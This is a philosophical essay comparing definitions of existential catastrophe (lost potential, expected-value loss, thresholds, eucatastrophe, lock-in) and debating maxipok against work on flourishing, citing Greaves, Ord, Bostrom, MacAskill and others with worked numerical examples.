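On the first reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. This is close to ordinary usage, in which a student's potential is the best she could become. It also makes any loss of potential irreversible by definition, since a future that is no longer possible cannot become possible again.

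Greaves doubts that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. If you skip the party where you would have met your life partner, you might still meet them some other way. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. The chance is absurdly small but not zero, so extinction itself would leave humanity's potential intact. The natural response is to count only realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic only if it is likely enough, and the first reading was supposed to do without probabilities.

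Her second objection uses a case that involves no exotic physics, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Most people would still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, and so would Ord, who explicitly includes cases in which "some remote chance of recovery" remains. However, the best possible future is exactly as good after the takeover as before, though much less likely.

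Some invented figures make the difference plain. Let the best possible future be worth 100 and life under the permanent regime be worth 0. Before the takeover, suppose that the expected value of the future was 60, because things might have gone well or badly. Suppose too that overthrowing the regime would restore the prospects humanity had before. The expected value after the takeover is then:

(0.01 × 60) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.6

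On the second reading, potential is this expected value, so 99 per cent of it is lost, whereas on the first none is lost. Greaves concludes more generally that an event can be an existential catastrophe simply because it moves a great deal of probability from much better futures to much worse ones.

The third reading, which is meant to preserve some of the word's ordinary meaning, defines humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Ord considers both this reading and the first. The third reading is attractive because it separates losing an opportunity from wasting one. A gifted student who never works has not lost her gifts, and Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The plain expected-value reading blurs this distinction,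 because a future that humanity will probably waste has a low expected value even if nothing prevents humanity from using it well.

Greaves rejects the third reading because many of the worst scenarios are catastrophes precisely because people are not expected to act well in them. A world dictatorship is the obvious example. If everyone followed the best course of action, the dictator would resign and the police would put down their weapons. Suppose the future was worth 90 before the takeover on the assumption that everyone would behave as well as possible. It is still worth about 90 afterwards:

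| Reading of "potential" | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value | 60 | 0.6 | 99% |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 90 | About 90 | Almost none |

A defender of the third reading could reply that if machines enforced the regime and nobody, including the dictator, could switch them off, good behaviour would no longer help, so humanity's potential would count as lost. She could also assume the best conduct only from the regime's subjects and treat the rulers' conduct as fixed. But she would then have to say, for each scenario, whose behaviour counts as part of humanity's potential and whose counts as an obstacle to it. Ord's phrase about the combined actions of every human includes dictators.

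Greaves concludes that only the second reading gives the right results, and that on this reading "potential" is another name for expected value. She would therefore replace "potential" with expected value in the definition.

### How much must be lost, and compared with what

Anyone who defines existential catastrophe as a loss of potential has to decide how much potential an event must destroy. Bostrom requires a "drastic" loss. Ord says the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little remaining, and says he leaves the thresholds vague. Convergence Analysis suggests "the vast majority", and classes smaller lasting losses as non-existential trajectory changes. Greaves, who faces the same choice in her own definition, thinks a threshold of either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable.

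The threshold for how much of humanity's potential must be lost in an existential catastrophe matters a great deal if many possible futures lie between excellent and worthless, and little if almost none do. For example, a forecaster might see a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century, a 1 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny that destroys 95 per cent of humanity's potential, and a 7 per cent chance of a mediocre world order that permanently destroys 60 per cent of it. Her probability of existential catastrophe would be 3 per cent with a threshold of 90 per cent, and 10 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent.

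A percentage also depends on its starting point, and different starting points can produce far larger gaps between estimates. In Forethought's *Better futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that he is close to thinking humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. To simplify, suppose that the chance of survival is 80 per cent and that every surviving civilisation settles permanently into a future worth 8 on a scale where the best is worth 100. The expected value at the outset is then 0.8 × 8, or 6.4.

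A future in which humanity survives is worth 8, a permanent loss of 92 per cent compared with the best feasible future. If a loss of at least 90 per cent counts as an existential catastrophe, every outcome is one and the risk is 100 per cent. Compared with the 6.4 that people could reasonably expect at the outset, however, a future worth 8 is a small improvement, so only extinction counts and the risk is 20 per cent.

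## Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a small chance of escape resembles Example B, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord used to argue for a definition based on expected value. In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping.

Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, which leaves it unclear whether this takeover counts. If it doesn't, the definition omits the kind of event that people worried about extinction should also try to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was never permanent, so the takeover seems to stop being a catastrophe after the fact. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". By "value" they mean whatever people care about and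 want in the world, and the probabilities they have in mind for calculating expected value are objective.

With the same figures as before, the takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 60 to 0.6, and a later escape can't change that. If the regime then closes off the last route of escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all of the remaining 0.6, even though that is only about a hundredth of the value the takeover destroyed. A forecaster using this definition should therefore estimate the probability of at least one existential catastrophe, since adding up the probabilities of separate events could count the same future twice.

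### Existential eucatastrophe

An escape from the regime would raise expected value as sharply as the takeover had lowered it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the appearance of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been too, to the extent that these were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and lists the settlement of space and the arrival of friendly advanced AI among possible future examples. Her version requires a gain comparable to or greater than the whole expected value of humanity's future before the event.

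A disappointing outcome may be a catastrophe or only a missed opportunity, depending on what people could expect beforehand. Greaves shows this with a simple model. To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, a dull one 20 and extinction 0, and that humanity will flourish if some event S happens and have a dull future if it doesn't.

| Probability of S beforehand | Expected value | Change if S happens | Change if S doesn't happen |
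|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | +317% | −17% |
| 50% | 60 | +67% | −67% |
| 95% | 96 | +4% | −79% |

Each future has the same value in every row, and only the probability of S changes. When S is unlikely, its happening is a eucatastrophe, and its failure to happen lowers expected value only slightly. When S is almost certain, its failure to happen is a catastrophe, while its happening adds little to expected value. In the middle row, anyone who makes S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope, provided that losing two thirds of expected value is enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

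The definition also affects whether near misses count as existential catastrophes. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a reader suggested that the Toba supervolcano was an existential catastrophe, or nearly one, assuming that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived it. Someone objected that humanity had not obviously lost most of its expected value. Another reader replied that extinction had been very likely during the disaster, so most of the expected value had been lost at the time. If so, Toba was an existential catastrophe, and the survivors' recovery was a eucatastrophe.

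### Greaves's condition

Greaves turns the definition into a formula. Let V be the value of whatever happens, C the event under examination, and X the event that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if:

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the expected loss of value from C. The bracket on the right is the expected loss of value from immediate extinction, which is what Greaves means by the expected value of humanity's future. The "large fraction" is α, which is below 1. If α is 0.9, an event must be more than nine tenths as bad as immediate extinction to count as an existential catastrophe.

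Comparing C with extinction avoids having to decide what counts as zero value for the universe as a whole. It also leaves out any value that would exist without humanity. But the formula works only if extinction would be very bad. If someone expects humanity's future to be slightly worse than nothing, the bracketed term is negative, and even an event that changes nothing satisfies the formula. Greaves accepts that people with this view would need a different benchmark.

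The formula does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates a vast number of people this century and subjects them all to unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and the world returns to normal. This could lower expected value as much as extinction would, even though humanity's prospects after 2200 would be as good as before. To exclude such cases, her preferred definition requires a "permanent loss".

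"Permanent" has to describe the loss of expected value. On the day of the takeover in Example B, the expected value of the future from 2200 onwards, or from any later date, becomes far lower than it was. If "permanent" meant that recovery never actually comes, a lucky escape would mean that the takeover had not been an existential catastrophe, and the puzzle about Bostrom's definition would return.

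### Secret lock-in

To use the formula, an analyst has to work out the expected value of the future assuming that C happens. She can't rely on observing how her own probabilities change, because she won't be alive to revise them if C is extinction, and because a bad day might make her more pessimistic about humanity without harming its prospects. Greaves therefore looks for a rule that converts present probabilities into new ones under which C is certain.

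She tests the possible rules on a case called "Secret lock-in" (a lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power has become effectively permanent). A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact the regime has AI technology that makes it permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Let D be the event in which everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D is only when people learn that it has happened.

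Suppose that, before D, the public evidence supports a 10 per cent probability that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 60 if it falls, so the expected value is 54.

Conditioning on D, the ordinary way of updating on evidence, means discarding every possibility in which D does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. People would rarely find compelling evidence of a permanent regime unless the regime was permanent, so it is permanent in nearly all the remaining possibilities. Expected value falls from 54 to almost 0, so D counts as an existential catastrophe.

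Counterfactual imaging tracks what D would cause. The analyst takes each possibility in which D does not happen and moves its probability to the possibilities that would have come about if D had happened. Finding out that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. A regime that is fragile without D is still fragile in the corresponding possibility with D, where people have found misleading evidence. The probability of a permanent regime therefore stays at 10 per cent and expected value at 54, so D is not a catastrophe.

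Decision theorists know this distinction from Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking it alone is excellent evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both.

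Imaging gives the intuitive answer about the takeover only if the analyst describes the takeover fully. Suppose the future's expected value was 60 before the takeover, and people would give any new dictatorship a 10 per cent chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers expected value only to 54, but adding "with technology that makes it permanent" to the description lowers it to 0. A forecaster who asks only about takeovers could therefore miss the catastrophe.

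Greaves doubts that counting D as a catastrophe would lead people to spend resources badly. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report worried that this classification would give people a reason not to investigate existential risks, since ignorance would keep expected value high. But an investigation can also raise expected value. If people learn the truth about the regime, expected value has a 10 per cent chance of becoming 0 and a 90 per cent chance of becoming 60. The average is still 54, so people gain nothing by staying ignorant.

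The choice of rule matters more for estimates. An analyst who uses conditioning must include the chance of terrible discoveries in her probability of existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought. He adds that a forecast of lost expected value can turn into a forecast of one's own opinions, such as being 50 per cent confident that one is more than 90 per cent confident of something. He prefers a fixed standard, such as what the forecaster would believe after thinking about the question for six months.

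### Objective chances and old catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they specified objective probabilities so that discoveries would not count as catastrophes. Greaves develops this option. If the relevant probabilities are objective chances, an analyst can compare expected value before and after an event without conditioning or imaging on it. In Secret lock-in, the regime's chance of lasting is close to 1 once its technology is in place, whatever anybody believes. Expected value collapses at that point, and D has no further effect on it.

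Objective chances also avoid what Greaves calls the problem of old catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, everyone has known this ever since, and someone asks in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Her evidence already includes the takeover, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes her probabilities. Expected value therefore does not fall, and the formula implies that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. With objective chances, she would compare the chances just before the takeover with those just after it.

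Someone who prefers evidential probabilities could also use the evidence people had before the takeover. The event would then be an existential catastrophe relative to that time, though not relative to 2023. Greaves points out that Bayesian accounts of science face a similar problem. Conditioning on a fact scientists already know cannot raise a theory's probability, yet old facts can support new theories. She expects an adequate answer to that problem to work for old catastrophes too.

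The harder question for the objective account is which chances to use. The chances given by fundamental physics are unsuitable, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event has ever lowered expected value. Greaves suggests using everyday chances instead, such as a fair coin's chance of landing heads. But biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels and might give the same regime different chances of lasting. In the online discussion, either Cotton-Barratt or Ord proposed imagining an outside observer who is well informed but doesn't know everything. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because they avoid the choice of level, though she thinks others could reasonably disagree.

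### Judging by results

An analyst could avoid these choices by judging events by their results. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future, rather than its expected value. On this definition, nobody could be certain on the day of a takeover that it was an existential catastrophe. If the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling soon, there is a 1 per cent chance that the takeover was not one. Forecasters could still estimate existential risk, and preventing a takeover that would probably ruin the future would still reduce it.

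The problem with this definition is that it can count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Suppose that you help somebody across the road. The small delay affects which people are born later, and a century afterwards this leads to a permanent world dictatorship. Helping that person caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but harmless. You could not have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to cause one, so the definition gives nobody a reason not to help.

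Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would exclude the road-crossing, but it would also exclude standard examples such as extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of the loss from them lies in the long future afterwards. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 is different, since people call it a catastrophe partly because the deaths are part of what they mean by "the tsunami". Counting only predictable losses works better, but Greaves thinks that once the definition depends on what people could have predicted, it may be more natural to use expected value directly.

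The road-crossing makes little difference to an estimate of the total risk, because the probability that something ruins the future is the same whether the estimator traces the ruin to a coup or to a pedestrian. The total does depend on how she treats futures in which humanity loses its prospects and later regains them.

### Five futures and several answers

An invented forecaster divides everything that could happen into five futures:

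| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 3% | 5 | 0.15 |
| Dictatorship, later escaped | 1% | 80 | 0.80 |
| Mediocre future | 44% | 30 | 13.20 |
| Flourishing future | 50% | 100 | 50.00 |
| **Expected value** | | | **64.15** |

By her estimates, the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, and the total risk of a permanently ruined future, through extinction or dictatorship, is 5 per cent. Judging futures by their results also gives 5 per cent if a ruined future is one whose value falls at least 90 per cent short of the expected 64.15. A future worth 5 counts as ruined because it falls 92 per cent short, but the escaped dictatorship does not count because it ends up better than expected.

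The expected-value account applies to events, and on the day of a takeover nobody knows whether humanity will escape. Both kinds of dictatorship therefore begin with the same event, which has a probability of 4 per cent. Conditioning on it gives an expected value of:

(0.03 × 5 + 0.01 × 80) ÷ 0.04 = 23.75

The takeover costs 40.4 of the original 64.15, or 63 per cent. A turn towards the mediocre future leaves an expected value of 30, a loss of 53 per cent. Extinction costs everything. The probability of an existential catastrophe is then:

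| Threshold α | Events that count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Extinction | 2% |
| 0.6 | Extinction, takeover | 6% |
| 0.5 | Extinction, takeover, mediocre turn | 50% |

With the threshold at 0.9, a takeover is not an existential catastrophe even though three quarters of takeovers are permanent, because the chance of escape preserves too much expected value. At 0.6, every takeover counts, including those from which humanity escapes. No threshold gives the 5 per cent obtained by adding up the probabilities of the ruined futures. Lowering α from 0.54 to 0.53 raises the forecaster's estimate from 6 to 50 per cent without any new evidence.

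The 50 per cent figure also depends on treating a turn towards mediocrity as an event. Greaves notes that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, whereas never founding one is not. Similarly, a civilisation might become mediocre because nobody ever did anything better. Convergence Analysis would allow an existential catastrophe to happen slowly, without anyone noticing. But if expected value fell from 64.15 to 30 in ten equal proportional steps, each step would reduce it by only about 7 per cent. If α were 0.5, the whole fall would count as an existential catastrophe, but no single step would.

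Changing the values can matter as much as changing the threshold. Suppose another forecaster accepts every probability in the table but thinks a permanent dictatorship would be far worse than extinction, and gives it a value of −100. Expected value at the outset is now 61, and after a takeover it is:

(0.03 × −100 + 0.01 × 80) ÷ 0.04 = −55

The loss from the takeover is now 116, or 190 per cent of the expected value of humanity's future. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even when α is 0.9, so the probability of existential catastrophe at that threshold rises from 2 to 6 per cent. On this account, the probability of existential catastrophe depends on a threshold and an axiology as well as on the likelihood of each future.

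### Whether the dependence matters

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, think this kind of ambiguity makes the main definitions unfit for rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how much expected value an event must destroy, and how likely the loss must be to last, for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. They would separate scientific work on global catastrophes and extinction from ethical arguments about which futures are worth having. They complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a risk of extinction.

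The five futures support their complaint about single figures, since forecasters who agreed on every probability could publish answers of 2 and 50 per cent. But restricting the scientific work to global catastrophes and extinction could leave out a bloodless takeover, which analysts can also study. Greaves suggests using the evaluative concept to decide which scenarios deserve attention, then analysing them in less evaluative terms. A political scientist could estimate the chance that one regime will control every country in 2100 without deciding how bad life under it would be. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend assessing extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment separately, so that evidence of serious harm is not mistaken for evidence that humanity could be eliminated.

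The table of five futures is partly an estimate of this kind, because readers can keep its probabilities and substitute their own values and threshold. But "mediocre" is a value judgement, so a forecaster would have to replace it with a description, such as "people remain on Earth with roughly today's technology". A government comparing the dangers of dictatorship and asteroids would still need to decide how bad each outcome was, but it could do so openly and without changing the forecasts.

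Greaves does not regard the vagueness of α as a fault, because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is also vague and she thinks the definition should match it. A vague concept can still classify clear cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, uses existential catastrophe as a "natural boundary" between permanent losses of control over AI and those from which society could recover.

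As with lost potential, the choice of threshold matters little if middling futures are unlikely. If the forecaster kept the original values but gave the mediocre future a probability of 1 per cent and the flourishing one 93 per cent, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 would produce answers between 2 and 7 per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom making a similar point, that the concept is less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures range continuously from bad to good.

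## The case against dividing futures into catastrophes and successes

If middling futures are unlikely, choosing between policies also becomes simpler. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule can then compare policies by that probability alone and ignore how good the OK outcomes are.

Bostrom bases the rule on the size of the loss. Even on his lowest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves, in expectation:

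10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives, and his estimates for a civilisation that settles space are vastly larger. He does not treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case always includes imminent catastrophe, and anyone following maximin should enjoy the present as if there were no future.

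The calculation shows that reducing existential risk is worth a great deal, but other work might be worth as much. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) made this objection using the idea of a trajectory change. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he only sped up development. The U.S. Constitution could easily have been different and is hard to amend, so drafting it changed the country's trajectory. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, although the term now usually covers only lasting changes in how good the future is. Preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future a millionth better through improved social norms, but it might also be harder, or more people might already be working on it.

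In an e-mail that Beckstead printed below his post, Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures don't divide sharply into good and bad. People would then need "a more complicated calculation". He added that extinction fits the division well, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course over time.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

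In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that likely futures do not divide in this way. They compare any action x with a baseline action b, which is to waste the time or money available. The gain in expected value from x is:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe after x and after b.
- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future after x and after b, given that no existential catastrophe happens.

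The first term, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Their sum is the action's whole effect if a future after a catastrophe is worth 0.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then:

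existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01  
trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05  
total: −0.04

Someone following maxipok would support forming the government, although it makes the future worse in expectation. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. The same person would still support it if the loss were 30 per cent, as long as that was too small to count as "drastic". If the loss were drastic, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe, and they would have to oppose it.

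One invented case cannot refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise claim: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact should achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

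This would follow from an assumption they call Dichotomy and some other modest assumptions. Dichotomy holds that, whatever people do, the value of the future will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other very high. If people can change the odds of ending up in each cluster, and differences in value within each cluster are comparatively tiny, then nearly all the good people can do is existential impact.

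### Why futures might form two clusters

Bostrom's remark about good civilisations approaching the best course suggests one defence of Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi compare this process to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, perhaps because its people would work out what was right and act on it.

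Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid any moral argument that could change his mind. His society would depend on his preferences, which could be almost anything.

Another argument for convergence relies on diminishing returns. Very rich people soon run out of ways to improve their own lives, but can keep doing good with each extra unit of resources. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak desire to do good might direct most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect cosmic resources for the sake of having them. People with moral aims may also have the wrong ones, and might, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

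In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one reader argued that people who want to do whatever is right, and who pool their evidence, should come to similar views about what is right. The reader conceded that this argument would not apply if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another cows. The argument is a good reason to expect some convergence, but it doesn't apply to the dictator, who doesn't want to do what is right.

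Near-best futures might instead be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. On one such view, an outcome's value always rises with total wellbeing, but by less and less, and never passes some maximum. MacAskill and Assadi grant that this is intuitive. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with little suffering and no environmental destruction. Intuitively, they think no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If this utopia is near the upper limit, many other futures probably are too.

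Dichotomy holds only if the ceiling on value is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already. A ceiling on total value also makes the value of present actions depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have lived. And if the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, value is almost linear in wellbeing over the small range humans can influence, so the ceiling hardly affects their choices.

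Bad futures are a more serious problem for this division. There may be a limit to how good a future can be, but there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad it can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in value, and the best action might be to make a terrible future less terrible. Humanity's survival could even be bad on balance. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and a universe full of suffering would be so much worse than any good future would be good that even a minute chance of it could outweigh everything good.

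One reader doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could end such lives. The reader made an exception for cases where someone inflicted suffering as a threat. This argument assumes that the victims could choose to end their lives, a choice farmed animals do not have today.

Someone could reject both convergence and a ceiling and still expect two clusters, if the best use of resources were far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". A hedonist might think valorium is whatever computing material generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether other likely uses with positive value would, on average, produce less than a thousandth as much value. If so, civilisations that don't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with those that do.

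One quick argument for this view is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. They dismiss it because people are not equally likely to choose every arrangement. General Motors, for example, makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Taken literally, that implies that an hour of ecstasy was worth well over a thousand ordinary hours to him. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence of extremes but far short of Russell's ratio. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.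 In informal polls, people were generally unwilling to risk a 50 per cent chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, partly because humans did not evolve to be happy and other minds might be capable of much more happiness.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, several groups might divide up space, and only some of them might produce valorium. The value of the future would then depend on how much space the producers controlled, and could lie anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. People could affect the shares in advance, and raising the producers' share from 30 to 31 per cent would be a lasting gain even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same.

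A reader of *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion. If a vast number of groups divide up space, their differences should average out, so most surviving futures will have about the same total value, and surviving until the division matters most. This argument works if the groups' values vary independently. But groups descended from one civilisation would probably share many of its values, so changing those values before the division could shift the average. The reader expected the average to be hard to influence, but that is a practical question, and the number of groups doesn't answer it.

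MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. If someone is unsure whether futures form two clusters, as Dichotomy claims, or spread out smoothly, her overall distribution will include many middling futures. They admit that this argument is too quick, because if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it could dominate her decisions even though she doubts it.

They reply that the same reasoning would make her decisions depend on ever more extreme theories. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose she gives a 90 per cent probability to the best use of resources being 10 times as good as an ordinary use, 9 per cent to its being 1,000 times as good, and 0.9 per cent to its being 100,000 times as good. If an ordinary use is worth 1 on every theory, the theories contribute:

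0.9 × 10 = 9  
0.09 × 1,000 = 90  
0.009 × 100,000 = 900

The least likely theory contributes the most to the total, and the total grows without limit if the series continues. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to those under which the most value is possible.

Maxipok has one other defence, which does not assume Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over millions of years, and only extinction has a lasting effect. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would justify only maximizing the chance that civilisation survives, a narrower aim than maxipok, because the effects of dictatorships would fade as well. They also think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

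### Surviving times flourishing

In a supplement to Forethought's *Better futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell reduce the problem to two quantities:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for "surviving", is the probability that nothing that happens this century makes a future of near-zero value almost certain. F, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of the forecaster's own distribution, and "near zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

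The first four rows of this table use their figures. The last row uses invented figures for someone who expects surviving civilisations to converge on something close to the best.

| S | F | Gain if S rises to 1 | Gain if F rises to 1 | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
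| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

In the second row, raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival. In the last row, survival has more room for improvement, so the comparison depends heavily on how much convergence the forecaster expects.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving may be worth less than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F averages 10 per cent. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world (0.38 ÷ 0.40). The expected value of F is then only 1.9 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19), so saving the world achieves about a fifth of what it would if F were 10 per cent.

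Flourishing has more room for improvement, but that doesn't make it easier to improve. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, this is probably why. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, whereas rights for AI systems or rules for dividing up space need laws and perhaps treaties. They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that the problem is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken at face value, these guesses favour flourishing by roughly a hundred to one. They conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which suggests they put little trust in the exact figures.

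### The case for putting survival first

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* emphasizes that reducing existential risk is as valuable in absolute terms as before. It argues only against making this the sole priority, and several readers thought that argument went too far.

A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Against Maxipok* that a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow, not by whether it is true. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, but the reader objected that they had not shown this would do more good than following maxipok. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better futures* essays with MacAskill, likewise treats maxipok and the aim of reaching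 a great future as approximations to maximizing expected value. Counterexamples such as the world government show that maxipok can fail, but not that people would do better with the alternative.

The same reader proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes might leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, and so count as existential catastrophes. This is plausible for a permanent tyranny, but less so for a constitution that slightly favours one group. Where the claim holds, much of the work that MacAskill and Assadi recommend on values and institutions would reduce existential risk, so followers of maxipok would already have reason to do it.

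Another reader argued that it is easier to cooperate on survival than on choosing lasting values. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. This is a strong practical argument, because preventing extinction serves almost everyone's aims. It also fits Bostrom's case for keeping humanity's options open while people are unsure what to value.

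In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva doubts that the choice between survival and flourishing matters much, because few interventions predictably help one rather than the other. Moorhouse lends this view some support by saying that concentrated power looks bad both to people aiming at a great future and to those trying to improve the default one. But even if both groups would choose the same projects, they would need different estimates to judge how much good those projects do.

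### Estimating more than one probability

Consider two invented forecasters, Ines and Karl, who each give a 10 per cent probability to a worthless future:

| Value of the future (best feasible = 100) | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% |
| 60 | 0% | 20% |
| 95 | 90% | 10% |
| **Expected value** | **85.5** | **39.5** |

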